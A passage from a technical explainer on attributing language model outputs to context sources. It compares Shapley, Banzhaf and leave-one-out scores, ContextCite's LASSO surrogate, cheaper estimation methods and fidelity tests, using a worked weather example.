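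4a² + (6 − 2a)² + 4a² = 12a² − 24a + 36

which is smallest at a = 1. The scores are 1, 1 and 4, the same as from averaging over orders.

The general proof compares two sources, i and j. Suppose we raise wᵢ slightly and lower wⱼ by the same amount. The total stays the same, so the constraints still hold, and predictions change only for subsets that contain exactly one of the two. At the best fit, no such change can reduce the error. Working this out gives

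wᵢ − wⱼ = Σ_T π(t + 1) · [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) ] / Σ_T π(t + 1)

where T runs over all sets of the other sources and t is the size of T. The gap between two scores is therefore a weighted average of the change in v when i takes j's place. Subtracting one Shapley value from another gives an average of exactly the same changes, with weights

t! (d − t − 2)! / (d − 1)!

These weights are the Kernel SHAP weights π(t + 1) divided by their sum. So any two regression weights differ by the same amount as the corresponding Shapley values. Both sets of scores also have the same total, so they are identical. For C and A in the weather example, T is either empty or contains only B. Replacing A by C leaves v unchanged when T is empty and raises it by 6 when B is present. The average is 3, which is the difference between C's score of 4 and A's score of 1.

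The result is older than machine-learning explanations. *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (Faigle and Grabisch, 2016) traces it to work by Charnes and colleagues in 1988, and Lundberg and Lee mention in a footnote that they came across the earlier version while writing their paper. The formula for the weights in Faigle and Grabisch is inverted. It has C(d − 2, s − 1), which would give the most weight to middle-sized subsets, but the Shapley value needs 1 / C(d − 2, s − 1).

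Lundberg and Lee justify these weights with three axioms. The surrogate must match the full prediction exactly, give absent features a score of zero, and never lower a feature's score when its effects grow (much like Young's monotonicity condition). Only the Shapley values satisfy all three, so LIME's weights must break at least one. But the regression adds no further support for the Shapley value, because Faigle and Grabisch prove that every linear rule for scoring players solves some least-squares problem with linear constraints. Shapley values are the best linear fit only if the fit must be exact at the empty and full prompts and prompts close to those two get more weight.

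Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values when it uses a sample of subsets instead of all of them. The two constraints still hold, so the estimated scores always have the right total, even when the individual scores are wrong. The errors in the individual scores depend on how many subsets the method samples and how it draws them. Later sampling schemes improve on the original.

### Equal weights and the Banzhaf value

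The simplest regression counts every subset equally and has no constraints, only an intercept. Its weights are Banzhaf values, named after John Banzhaf, who in the 1960s studied how much power weighted voting gives to each voter. The Banzhaf value of source i is its average marginal contribution over all subsets of the others:

βᵢ = (1 / 2^(d−1)) Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

This is also the mean of v over the subsets that contain i, minus the mean over those that don't. *Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof that the regression returns this difference. Across all subsets, the presence of source i is uncorrelated with the presence of any other source j, because j is in half of the subsets with i and half of those without. Each weight is therefore the same as it would be in a regression on that source alone, and a regression on a single yes-or-no variable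 returns the difference between the two group means.

In the weather example, the four subsets with C have values 0, 6, 6 and 6, with a mean of 4.5, and the four without C are all 0. The subsets with A have a mean of 3 and those without A a mean of 1.5. The same holds for B, so the fitted surrogate is

g = −1.5 + 1.5 z_A + 1.5 z_B + 4.5 z_C

The scores sum to 7.5, although the three documents together raise v by only 6. The sum can also be far below the total increase in v. Suppose ten documents each contain the whole answer, so that any one of them is enough to raise v by 6. Each has a Shapley value of 0.6. But each changes v only when the other nine are absent, which is true of one of the 512 subsets of those nine, so its Banzhaf value is about 0.012 and the ten values sum to about 0.12. Anyone using Banzhaf values to divide a payment would have to rescale them, and rescaling would not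 help if noise or rounding errors were larger than the values themselves.

Without an intercept, the same regression on zeros and ones gives 3.75 for C and 0.75 each for A and B, which are not Banzhaf values. Liu and colleagues avoid the need for an intercept by coding presence as +½ and absence as −½.

Faigle and Grabisch credit Hammer and Holzman with proving that the equal-weight fit gives the Banzhaf value. So do *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) and *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of methods that explain a model by deleting parts of its input. Liu and colleagues, however, write that Hammer and Holzman's 1992 paper covered only games where v is 0 or 1 and never falls when a player joins. The proof above doesn't need these conditions, so it also applies to log-odds, which satisfy neither.

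The Banzhaf and Shapley values are closely related. Suppose we keep each source independently with probability q and average each source's marginal contributions over the resulting prompts. In the weather example, A makes a difference when C is present and B isn't, so its score is 6q(1 − q). C makes a difference when at least one of the others is present, so its score is 6(1 − (1 − q)²).

| Score | A | B | C | Sum |
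|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (q = 1) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| q = 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 5.94 | 7.02 |
| Banzhaf (q = 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Shapley (average over all q from 0 to 1) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

A Banzhaf value therefore describes prompts that contain about half the sources. With 98 sentences, almost every subset contains between 35 and 63. The Shapley value weights every subset size equally, from an empty prompt to a full one.

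This difference matters more on some datasets than on others. On census data, *Explaining by Removing* found that Shapley and Banzhaf scores were fairly close. On images of handwritten digits, Shapley values better identified the pixels whose removal hurt the classifier most. With removed pixels set to zero, the average damage was 10.3 for Shapley values and 5.6 for Banzhaf values. The paper attributes this advantage to the test, which removes pixels step by step until none are left and so covers subsets of every size, as the Shapley value does. A test on images with about half their pixels removed at random might well have favoured the Banzhaf value.

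### Robustness to noise

The main argument for the Banzhaf value comes from research on training data. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) wanted to score each training example by its contribution to a model's accuracy. In this setting, v(S) is the accuracy of a model trained only on the examples in S, and it varies from run to run because training is partly random. They scored 20 images, five of them mislabelled, in five runs that differed only in their random seeds. The rankings from different runs were almost uncorrelated, with an average rank correlation of about 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for Shapley values.

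To compare scoring rules, Wang and Jia define a rule's safety margin as the smallest total disturbance to the values of v that could reverse its ranking of some pair of examples. They prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin of all semivalues, which are the rules that satisfy the Shapley axioms except possibly efficiency. Semivalues include leave-one-out and the Shapley value.

The reason is easiest to see with ordinary random noise. For all three rules, the gap between two sources' scores is a weighted average of the changes in v when one source replaces the other. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on one change. The Shapley value spreads the weight unevenly over all the changes, while the Banzhaf value spreads it evenly, which makes the errors cancel as much as possible. If there are ten sources and each of the 1,024 values of v has an independent error with a standard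 deviation of 1, the gap between two scores has a standard deviation of 1.41 for leave-one-out, 0.24 for Shapley values and 0.09 for Banzhaf values.

This advantage matters less for context attribution. When v is the probability of a fixed response, the same prompt gives the same value every time, apart from small numerical differences. The noise returns if the model writes a new answer for each subset and a judge grades it. The theorem also covers only pairs in which one source adds more than the other, on average, at every subset size. C and A in the weather example don't qualify, because each has a value of 0 on its own. A stable average over prompts with about half their sources is also of little use to someone who only runs full prompts.

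### ContextCite's algorithm

ContextCite applies the common procedure to language model responses. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe it as roughly LIME with every sample counting equally. Other features, including the use of LASSO, follow earlier work that used surrogates to trace predictions back to training examples. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw m ablations. Each keeps every sentence with probability ½, independently of the others.
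2. For each ablation, compute the probability p of the original response, or of the statement to attribute, and convert it to log-odds, y.
3. Fit a linear surrogate with LASSO, which minimizes

   (1 / 2m) Σⱼ (yⱼ − g(zⱼ))² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

   with λ = 0.01. The first sum runs over the ablations and the second over the sentences.
4. Return the weights as scores, leaving out the intercept.

LIME fits probabilities, but the weather example shows why log-odds suit a linear model better. The answer has a probability of about 5% in five of the eight subsets and 95% in the other three. A linear model fitted to those probabilities predicts an impossible −18% for the empty prompt. However, the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that with log-odds, the weights no longer give changes in the model's output probability, which is what most people would take a score to mean. For example,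 a weight of 2 raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but raises 99% only to 99.9%.

The paper's main example is a question about the weather in Antarctica in January, which Llama-3-8B answers using a Wikipedia article of 98 sentences as context. From 32 ablations, Cohen-Wang and colleagues obtained scores of 58.1 for the sentence about temperatures on the Antarctic Peninsula and 33.9 for a sentence about McMurdo Station. The next score they show is 3.06. The scores are so large because the response is several sentences long, and the log-odds of a long exact text can fall by a large amount.

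Removing both main sentences lowers the log-odds by about the sum of the drops from removing each one alone, so a linear surrogate fits well. If the article had given the McMurdo temperatures twice, the effects of removing sentences would have been much harder to approximate with a linear model.

The article's sentence on McMurdo gives monthly mean temperatures from −26 °C in August to −3 °C in January. The model's answer left out August and gave −26 °C to −3 °C as the range for January. The sentence's high score is still correct, because the numbers came from it.

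### How 32 ablations can cover 98 sentences

Fitting 98 weights and an intercept normally requires at least 99 ablations. With 32, infinitely many linear models match every recorded value exactly, and ordinary least squares can't determine which to use. LASSO selects one by penalizing large weights, which tends to set most of them to exactly zero and so helps if only a few sentences affect the output.

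Suppose only one sentence matters, and it raises v whenever it is present. An irrelevant sentence matches this pattern in an ablation if it is present when v is high or absent when v is low, which happens by chance half the time. After seven ablations, fewer than one of the other 97 sentences should have matched every time on average, and after fourteen the expected number is below 0.01. Doubling the length of the article requires only one more ablation, so the number needed grows with the logarithm of d, the number of sentences.

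If k sentences matter, their effects overlap and the problem is harder, but a number of ablations proportional to k log d is still enough, by a standard theorem on sparse regression that Cohen-Wang and colleagues take from a textbook by Wainwright. For two relevant sentences out of 98, k log d is about 9. The theorem leaves out a constant factor, so we can't use it to determine whether 32 ablations is the right number. It does imply that the number needed depends mainly on how many sentences the statement uses and only slightly on how many the context contains.

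Two conditions have to hold. First, the ablations must be random and independent. This is easy to ensure because the analyst chooses them, whereas in most regressions the analyst has to accept the correlations already in the data. Second, the effects must be close to linear and mostly zero, which depends on the model and the text. Nonlinear effects act like noise in the regression, so more of them means more ablations are needed.

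Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed sentences from the context one at a time and counted a sentence as relevant if removing it at least doubled or halved the probability of the statement. For 95% of statements, at most 11 sentences were relevant when the model summarized news, and at most 6 when it answered questions from Natural Questions, a dataset whose articles average about 103 sentences. The researchers also found that LASSO predicted the effects of unseen ablations better than ordinary least squares when both were fitted to few ablations.

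The one-at-a-time count is a leave-one-out test, so it misses sentences that repeat each other, just as leave-one-out gave A and B a score of 0. Random ablations remove both of two such sentences a quarter of the time, and the probability then drops. More sentences can therefore matter to the regression than these counts suggest, particularly in search results where many pages repeat the same report. LASSO's better performance on unseen ablations is stronger evidence that the effects were sparse in these datasets.

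### What the penalty does to the scores

With all 2^d subsets and no penalty, ContextCite's regression would return exact Banzhaf values, and the penalty shrinks these toward zero. If the indicators are coded as 0 and 1, applying the formula in step 3 to all subsets reduces the size of every weight by 4λ, or 0.04, and sets any smaller weight to zero. In the weather example, C would score 4.46 instead of 4.5, and A and B would each score 1.46 instead of 1.5. Rescaling the indicators or the log-odds before the fit would change the size of the reduction but leave the same pattern.

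A reduction of 0.04 hardly matters for a score of 58.1, but it does for facts that many sources repeat. The ten documents that each contain the whole answer have Banzhaf values of 0.012, which is below the cutoff. LASSO would give all ten a score of exactly zero, even though the model couldn't answer without at least one of them. A zero from ContextCite can therefore mean that a source is irrelevant, that the model already knew its content, or that enough other sources say the same thing.

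When the sample is small, the penalty has a larger effect because sentences are more likely to be strongly correlated by chance. In the Antarctica example, for a sentence that matters, on average about one of the other 97 sentences is present or absent together with it in at least 23 of the 32 ablations. It is then hard to separate their effects with the regression. LASSO tends to give most of the weight to one of two correlated columns and little or nothing to the other. The larger weight may go to the wrong sentence, or the weight may be split in a way that a different random sample would not reproduce.

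Two identical sentences don't have correlated columns of zeros and ones, because the method keeps or removes each sentence independently. So LASSO has no built-in tendency to credit only one of two copies, and with enough ablations both get the same score if they affect the model in the same way. With 32 ablations, one copy can still score much higher than the other by chance.

LIME avoids part of the shrinkage by refitting its K chosen words without a penalty, whereas ContextCite reports the penalized weights. This difference matters little for finding the few most influential sentences, because shrinking the large weights a little rarely changes their order. It matters more to someone who reads a score as the size of an effect.

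ContextCite's scores are thus penalized estimates of Banzhaf values. They don't satisfy efficiency, and running more ablations would not turn them into Shapley values, though they are sometimes grouped with Shapley-based methods because both come from a regression on ablations. Estimating Shapley values would require different weights on the subsets, the two exact constraints, and no penalty. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared their method with a version of Kernel SHAP that uses the Shapley weights but also fits with LASSO, and theirs found more influential sentences, especially with few ablations. Since Lundberg and Lee's theorem requires a fit without a penalty, that comparison tests two ways of weighting a sparse regression and doesn't show that exact Shapley values would have done worse.

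## Reducing the number of model calls

Exact Shapley values for n sources take 2ⁿ evaluations of v, which is 1,024 for ten documents and about a million for twenty. Each evaluation takes at least one pass through the model, and more if a judge grades the output. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, scored Amazon reviews by how much they improved a summary written by GPT-4o. Eight reviews have 255 non-empty subsets, and each subset needed its own summary and four gradings, so one query cost about $1.30. At that rate, Perplexity, a search engine with about 400 million queries a month, would pay about $520 million a month to score its sources.

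### Sampling orders

Permutation sampling draws a random order of the sources, adds them to the prompt one at a time, records the change after each addition, and averages each source's changes over many orders. With n sources, each order takes n − 1 new evaluations, because all orders share the empty and the full prompt. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving the error takes four times as many orders.

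A standard inequality turns this into a guarantee. If every marginal contribution lies in a range of width V, then with probability 1 − δ, N orders bring all n estimates to within

V · √( log(2n/δ) / 2N )

of the true values. Suppose ten documents each add between 0 and 6. To get every score within 0.5 with 95% confidence, the formula asks for 432 orders, or about 3,900 evaluations, almost four times the cost of the exact calculation. For 100 sentences it asks for 598 orders and about 59,000 evaluations. That is tiny next to 2¹⁰⁰ but far too many for a live search engine. Ye and Yoganarasimhan cite a proof that no unbiased method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor if it knows nothing about v except its range. Actual errors are usually smaller than the bound, and a program that stores its results never evaluates the same subset twice.

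*Data Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019), a paper on valuing training examples, introduced a shortcut called TMC-Shapley (truncated Monte Carlo). It stops working through an order once v is close to its final value and gives the remaining sources zero for that order. In the weather example, this loses nothing because v has reached 6 once C and A are in the prompt, and B adds nothing. The shortcut relies on sources added late having little effect on v. A document that contradicts the answer can lower v even when added late, and the method misses that drop if the document comes after the stopping point.

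The saving also depends on the threshold. Ye and Yoganarasimhan stopped when a summary's grade reached 9.5 out of 10. They list all eight exact Shapley values for only one query. Those values sum to 9.0, so the summary of all eight reviews probably had a grade of about 9, and few orders can have reached the threshold.

Beta Shapley, from Kwon and Zou (2022), changes the value being estimated rather than the sampling method. The Shapley value averages equally over all probabilities q of keeping each source. Beta Shapley instead draws q from a beta distribution, which can favour small or large subsets. In the weather example, Beta(4, 1) favours nearly full prompts and gives 0.8 each to A and B and 5.6 to C. Beta(1, 4) favours nearly empty prompts and gives 0.8 each to A and B and 2 to C. Kwon and Zou preferred small subsets because one more example hardly changes a model already trained on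 thousands, and training noise hides the change. This concern, like the Banzhaf value's robustness to noise, matters little when v is the probability of a fixed response. Someone who cares about prompts like those a retriever produces would want to favour large subsets.

### Pairing opposites

Pairing each random order with its reverse, as Patel and colleagues do in one of their baselines, makes better use of the same budget. This helps because of how orders assign the Harsanyi dividends from the uniqueness proof. In any order, the dividend of a pair of sources goes entirely to whichever arrives second, and in the reverse order it goes to the other. Averaging the two orders gives each source half, which is its share under the Shapley value. So if v has no interactions among three or more sources, a single order and its reverse give the exact scores. For ten documents that takes 20 evaluations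 instead of 1,024.

The weather example has a three-way dividend of −6, so pairing reduces the error there but does not eliminate it. C's contribution in a single random order has a variance of 8. Averaging two independent orders reduces the variance to 4, while averaging an order with its reverse reduces it to 2. The benefit of pairing is smaller for A, whose variance is 2.5 with two independent orders and 2 with an order and its reverse.

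Reversing the order produces the complements of the original sets. Kernel SHAP can therefore use the same technique. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2021) draw each random subset together with its complement.

*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) changes which subsets Kernel SHAP draws. The leverage of a subset measures how strongly the fitted weights can depend on its value. In this regression, leverage is proportional to 1/C(n, s) for a subset of size s, so sampling by leverage picks every size from 1 to n − 1 equally often. With ten documents, 22% of the draws hold one document or nine, compared with 39% if Kernel SHAP draws subsets in proportion to their weights. The method reweights the regression so that it still estimates the Shapley values.

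Musco and Witter prove that O(n log n) evaluations are enough. But the accuracy they guarantee depends on how well a linear model fits v, so the guarantee is weak when strong redundancy or synergy makes the fit poor.

### Scoring groups of similar documents

None of these samplers reads the documents. Ye and Yoganarasimhan propose Cluster Shapley, which uses the text to decide which subsets are worth evaluating:

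1. Turn each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Group the documents so that no two in the same group are further apart than a chosen distance ε.
3. Join the documents in each group into one long document, and compute exact Shapley values for the groups.
4. Divide each group's value equally among its members.

With m groups, this takes 2ᵐ − 1 evaluations. The method only requires running the model and grading its outputs, not access to its internals. In one query about the quality of a game controller, setting ε = 0.05 reduced eight reviews to six groups and cut the evaluations from 255 to 63. Two reviews that praised the low price without giving details landed in the same group. Their exact values were 0.59 and 0.53, and the method gave both 0.58.

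The stated assumption is that similar documents deserve similar scores. The method also requires that grouping documents leave their combined score unchanged, which fails in the weather example. A and B are near-copies, so they form one group, and C forms another. The two groups are worth nothing separately and 6 together, so each gets 3. The documents therefore score 1.5, 1.5 and 3, while their exact Shapley values are 1, 1 and 4. A and B should get equal scores, but merging them ignores the fact that either can replace the other, which raises their combined score and lowers C's. With five copies of the weather report, the method still gives C 3, although its exact value is 5. The paper's error bound includes a term for this effect, which is zero when every document is its own group. The merged scores may even be preferable for a payment scheme, because a publisher gains nothing by posting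 duplicates.

The test covered 48 queries about 24 products. The average exact value of a review was 1.08, and the mean absolute errors were:

| Method | Share of the 255 subsets evaluated | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | under 1% | 0.33 |
| Split by similarity to the query | under 1% | 0.34 |
| Cluster Shapley, ε = 0.70 | 2% | 0.23 |
| Cluster Shapley, ε = 0.50 | 18% | 0.19 |
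| Cluster Shapley, ε = 0.20 | 60% | 0.09 |
| Cluster Shapley, ε = 0.01 | 77% | 0.04 |

On small budgets, permutation sampling, its truncated version and Kernel SHAP all had errors above 0.4, which was worse than an equal split that requires no sampling. Above about 150 subsets, the four methods were equally accurate. Ye and Yoganarasimhan emphasize percentage errors, which were 158% for the equal split and 32% for the split by similarity. The two rules have almost the same absolute error, so the difference must come largely from reviews whose exact value is close to zero.

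Reviews of one product can usually be understood separately, which makes this a favourable test for grouping. Questions that combine facts from several documents would be harder.

### Crediting each point to its best document

Patel and colleagues avoid subsets altogether by choosing a v whose Shapley values follow from a formula. MaxShapley builds v from the grades, between 0 and 1, that a language model gives each document on each key point of the answer:

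v(S) = Σⱼ wⱼ · max_{i ∈ S} aᵢⱼ

where aᵢⱼ is document i's grade on point j and wⱼ is the weight of the point. (All weights were equal in the experiments.) Each point earns the grade of its best available document, and a second document that supports it less well adds nothing. By the additivity axiom, we can score each point separately and add up the results.

Suppose three documents have grades of 2, 5 and 6 on one point, on a scale of 10. We can split the maximum for any set into three layers. The set earns 2 if it contains any of the documents, another 3 if it contains the second or the third, and another 1 if it contains the third. Within a layer, the documents that can supply it are interchangeable and the others never matter, so the axioms divide it equally among the former:

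| Layer | Worth | Document graded 2 | Document graded 5 | Document graded 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 to 5 | 3 | – | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 to 6 | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 0.67 | 2.17 | 3.17 |

For m documents sorted from the lowest grade to the highest, with a₀ = 0, the document in position r gets

φᵣ = Σ_{ℓ=1}^{r} (a_ℓ − a_{ℓ−1}) / (m − ℓ + 1)

The only model calls are the ones that split the answer and assign the grades.

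This v can't represent synergy, where two documents are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Adding document i to a set raises the value of a point only if i's grade exceeds the best grade already there, and then by the difference. That increase never gets larger as the set grows. In the weather example, A and C are each worth 0 alone but 6 together, which no choice of grades can reproduce.

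Instead, the key points break up the synergy. The answer "sunny" becomes two points, that Savrak is the capital and that it is sunny in Savrak. C supports the first, and A and B support the second. If the total is 6, C gets 3 and A and B get 1.5 each, the same scores that grouping gave. One test question in the paper asks which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in a 1945 film. The key points are that Shirley Temple played the part and that she served as Chief of Protocol of the United States. If each fact has its own document, each document gets half the credit. That seems a sensible way to pay two publishers, but it doesn't show that a model without outside knowledge would need both documents to answer. If one point depends on two documents, as when the answer compares two dates, each document gets only a partial grade and the maximum never reaches full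 support.

MaxShapley works with any search model because it uses only the question, the documents and the answer. Patel and colleagues tested it on about 100 questions from each of three datasets, with six documents per question. On MuSiQUE, a set of multi-step reasoning questions, they compared MaxShapley's top-ranked documents with those human annotators had marked as relevant. The overlap was 0.88, where 1 is perfect, and MaxShapley used 5.4% as many tokens as computing exact Shapley values. Kernel SHAP needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for a similar overlap. On the full dataset, which also has questions of three to five steps, the average overlap was lower but above 0.70.

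The rankings also agreed fairly well with exact Shapley values for a v in which a judge grades a new answer for each subset. But the judge was unreliable, giving grades of 0.3 and 1.0 to two answers that meant the same. On two of the three datasets, MaxShapley matched the human labels better than the exact values did. These labels record which documents are relevant, so the result is evidence that MaxShapley finds supporting documents, but it does not show whether those documents influenced the answer.

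### Making each call cheaper

Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can also reduce the computation each ablation takes. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) does this for T5 models, which encode the whole input before a separate decoder writes the answer. It estimates a variant of the Shapley value. For each answer the model might give, a source's score is the average rise in that answer's probability when the source is added to the prompt, with falls counted as zero. Because falls are ignored, the scores can add up to more than the total change in probability.

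Much of the reduction comes from scoring whole documents first, then sentences within the documents that pass a threshold, then words within the important sentences. The method also reuses earlier answers, because a shortened prompt usually leads to an answer the model has already given for another subset. The program checks all earlier answers in one pass and generates a new one word by word only if none fits.

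With ten documents and 100 sampled orders, plain permutation sampling took 12 to 20 hours per question on one graphics processor, while TextGenSHAP took about an hour. With ten orders, TextGenSHAP cut the time for the larger model from about two hours to five minutes. Scoring whole documents took less than ten seconds on a version of T5 that encodes each passage separately, because the program can encode every passage once and then ablate passages by hiding their encodings from the decoder. This method doesn't carry over directly to most current chat models, in which the encoding of a passage depends on everything before it.

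Enouen and colleagues measured accuracy indirectly, by using the scores to reorder search results. On Natural Questions, the area under the curve for finding relevant passages rose from 84.2 to 88.5, but attention weights reached 88.4 with far less computation. On a second dataset with its original labels, the score fell from 80.2 to 77.3, while a Banzhaf-style version that kept each source with 10% probability raised it to 82.4. The extra computation for Shapley weights therefore brought little benefit in this test.

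AttriBoT (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) approximates leave-one-out scores. Deleting a source doesn't affect how the model processes the text before it, so AttriBoT stores that part of the computation and reuses it. With sources of equal length, this saves about half the computation. AttriBoT also scores paragraphs before sentences, and can replace the target model with a smaller one from the same family. The paper reports that the combination runs more than 300 times faster than direct leave-one-out and stays closer to the target model's scores than earlier attribution methods do. Using the smaller model saves the most computation, but assumes that it uses its context the way the large one does. The large model may have memorized a fact that the small one can only get from the context, in which case the small model's scores will overstate how much the source mattered.

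TracLLM (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) searches long contexts for the few passages responsible for an output, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. It divides the context into groups, scores them, keeps the K highest-scoring groups and splits each in two, repeating the process until only single passages remain. With 1,000 passages and K = 5, this takes about eight rounds of ten groups each. The scoring rule can be leave-one-out, a Shapley estimate or another method, and this choice determines what access to the model is needed.

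These searches assume that a group containing an important passage gets a high score. If two copies of a passage fall into different groups, leave-one-out gives both groups a score of zero, and the search may discard both in the first round. AttriBoT's hierarchy has the same weakness, and scoring sentences more carefully later can't fix it.

### Learning to predict the scores

Another option is to run many ablations once, in advance, and train a predictor of their results. *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, by Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, predicts them from attention weights. A language model has hundreds of attention heads, components that each determine how much every token draws on earlier tokens. The method uses ablations of many training examples to learn one coefficient per head, because a plain average of the heads' weights is known to be a poor guide to influence. It then scores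 a source by adding up the attention that the response gives it in each head, multiplied by that head's coefficient. Scoring a new response takes one pass and no ablations. The paper reports that the method is about as accurate as surrogates that use many ablations. The user needs access to every attention head and has to learn new coefficients for each model.

Chen and colleagues' Shapley Context Pruning trains a small network to predict v itself, which makes it possible to evaluate thousands of subsets without running the language model. The resulting scores estimate Shapley values for the network's v, and they are close to the language model's Shapley values only if the network's predictions are accurate for subsets of every size. A network trained mostly on nearly full contexts may be inaccurate for small subsets, which count just as much in the average.

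TokenShapley (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) attributes single words of a response, such as a name or a year. It replaces the model with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the places in the context where the model's hidden state was most similar and predicts the next word by a vote among the words that followed them. Shapley values for such classifiers can be computed exactly with little more than sorting. The method needs the hidden states but no ablations, and the paper reports accuracy 11% to 23% higher than earlier methods on token-level attribution. However, the values describe the classifier, and they apply to the language model only to the extent that it also picks its next word by finding similar passages. This is plausible for copied numbers but doubtful for a conclusion drawn from two documents.

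### All leave-one-out scores from a few gradients

Learned predictors have no guarantee for the response being attributed. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove a guarantee for leave-one-out scores. Computing these scores directly takes one call per source, so scoring every token in a 50,000-token prompt takes 50,000 calls. Under a condition they call stability, the number of calls needed doesn't grow with the length of the context.

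They first make deletion gradual. Each token gets a setting wᵢ between 0 (present) and 1 (deleted), which reduces the weight of that token in every attention head. Let f(w) be the log-probability of the response at those settings. Near the full prompt, where every wᵢ is 0, we can write f as a Taylor series:

f(w) = f(0) + Σᵢ Tᵢ wᵢ + Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ wᵢwⱼ + Σᵢⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ wᵢwⱼwₖ + …

Deleting only token i leaves the terms in which no other token appears:

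f(eᵢ) = f(0) + Tᵢ + Tᵢᵢ + Tᵢᵢᵢ + …

Backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, gives all the Tᵢ at once. The second-order terms are harder because there are n² of them. The algorithm picks a random direction g, whose entries have mean 0 and variance 1, and measures how the gradient changes in that direction. For every token i, this yields the sum of Tᵢⱼgⱼ over all j. Multiplying by gᵢ and averaging over several random directions leaves Tᵢᵢ, because the products gᵢgⱼ of two different entries average to zero. Higher orders work the same way, except that the entries of g must be complex numbers. Finally, the algorithm finds the tokens with the least certain estimates and actually deletes each one.

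Stability limits the size of the coefficients. For every order r and every B > 0, the square root of the sum of all squared coefficients of order r is at most α(B)/Bʳ, where α doesn't grow with the length of the context. The proof uses B = 4, so the bound falls by a factor of four with each order, from α(4)/16 for the second to α(4)/64 for the third, and a few orders are enough. Since the bound covers all the coefficients of an order together, only a limited number of tokens can have large ones, and the real deletions can handle those tokens however long the context is.

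Under this condition, on the order of √log(1/ε) / ε calls bring all the estimates within ε · α(4) of the true values with 99% probability. An earlier sketching technique, adapted from work on training data, would need on the order of log(n)/ε² calls. With the constants in the proof, ε = 0.05 takes about 24,000 calls, so the method is guaranteed to need fewer calls than direct deletion only for contexts longer than about 24,000 tokens. Proofs of this kind are rarely tight, and far fewer calls may be enough in practice. Most of the calls also take more computation than an ordinary pass, because they compute gradients and several orders of derivatives, so the user needs the model's weights.

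Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor if it uses only the value of f, its gradient and the gradient's derivatives along chosen directions. If f is quadratic, with a matrix A of coefficients, the leave-one-out values are the diagonal entries of A, and each query gives little more than the products of A with two vectors. If A is random, too few products leave most of the diagonal uncertain, so at least one estimate is likely to be far off. The bound doesn't apply to methods that use the structure of the network in other ways.

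The experiment used Llama-3.2-1B and a prompt of 12 short news items. The question asked what colour a ceramic coating turns when heated, and only the seventh item contained the answer, blue. The researchers deleted that item directly and used sketches only for the 11 irrelevant ones. For these, the estimated size of the coefficients fell over the first four orders, as stability requires. Their sketches also varied less than the earlier kind on the same budget. They call the experiments "extremely minimal" and acknowledge that direct deletion might be faster with 12 items. Because only one item mattered to the answer, the experiment did not test whether the condition holds in the harder case where many sources matter.

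Even a perfect version of the algorithm would not give Shapley values. These depend on prompts with most of their sources missing, far from the full prompt where the series starts. When 50 sources are missing, the bound on the neglected terms involves α(28) instead of α(4), and stability doesn't keep α(28) small. The algorithm also averages away the terms that Shapley values need. In the weather example, let a, b and c be the settings for the three documents. The simplest smooth version of v is

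f = 6(1 − c)(1 − ab) = 6 − 6c − 6ab + 6abc

The term −6ab represents the loss of the answer when both weather reports are removed. It involves two sources, so it drops out of every leave-one-out score, and A and B get zero.

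## Tests of fidelity

An attribution method has high fidelity if its scores predict what the model does when some sources are missing. To measure this, researchers run new ablations and compare the results with the scores. They use five main tests, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

### What each test rewards

The simplest test removes the k sources with the highest scores and records how far the log-probability of the original response falls:

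top-k drop = log p(R | all sources, Q) − log p(R | all sources except the top k, Q)

A method does better on this test if removing its k top-scoring sources causes a larger drop in the response's log-probability. The result depends only on which sources are in the top k, not on the size of their scores or how the rest are ranked. At k = 1, no method can beat exact leave-one-out scores, because they always pick the source whose removal lowers the log-probability most. A long response can lose more log-probability than a short one, so the drop can rank methods on the same responses but can't show how good the best of them is.

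The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which comes from research on training data, tests all the scores together. For each of a set of random ablations, the tester adds up the scores of the remaining sources and measures the probability of the response. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between these sums and probabilities. It is 1 if the sums rank the ablations in the same order as the probabilities do, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. Only the order matters, so doubling every score or replacing probabilities with log-odds does not change the LDS.

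Error on held-out ablations is a stricter test than the LDS. It compares a surrogate's predictions with the actual values of v on ablations left out of the fit, usually as a root mean squared error (RMSE). A surrogate that ranks the ablations correctly but predicts the wrong magnitudes has a high LDS and a large error.

The weather example is small enough to run these three tests on all eight subsets. The last row gives every document an equal share of the total.

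| Scores | A | B | C | Fall in v without the top source | LDS | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0.86 | 1.73 |
| Banzhaf | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 | 0.86 | 1.50 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0.77 | 2.12 |
| Equal split | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 on average | 0.77 | 2.12 |

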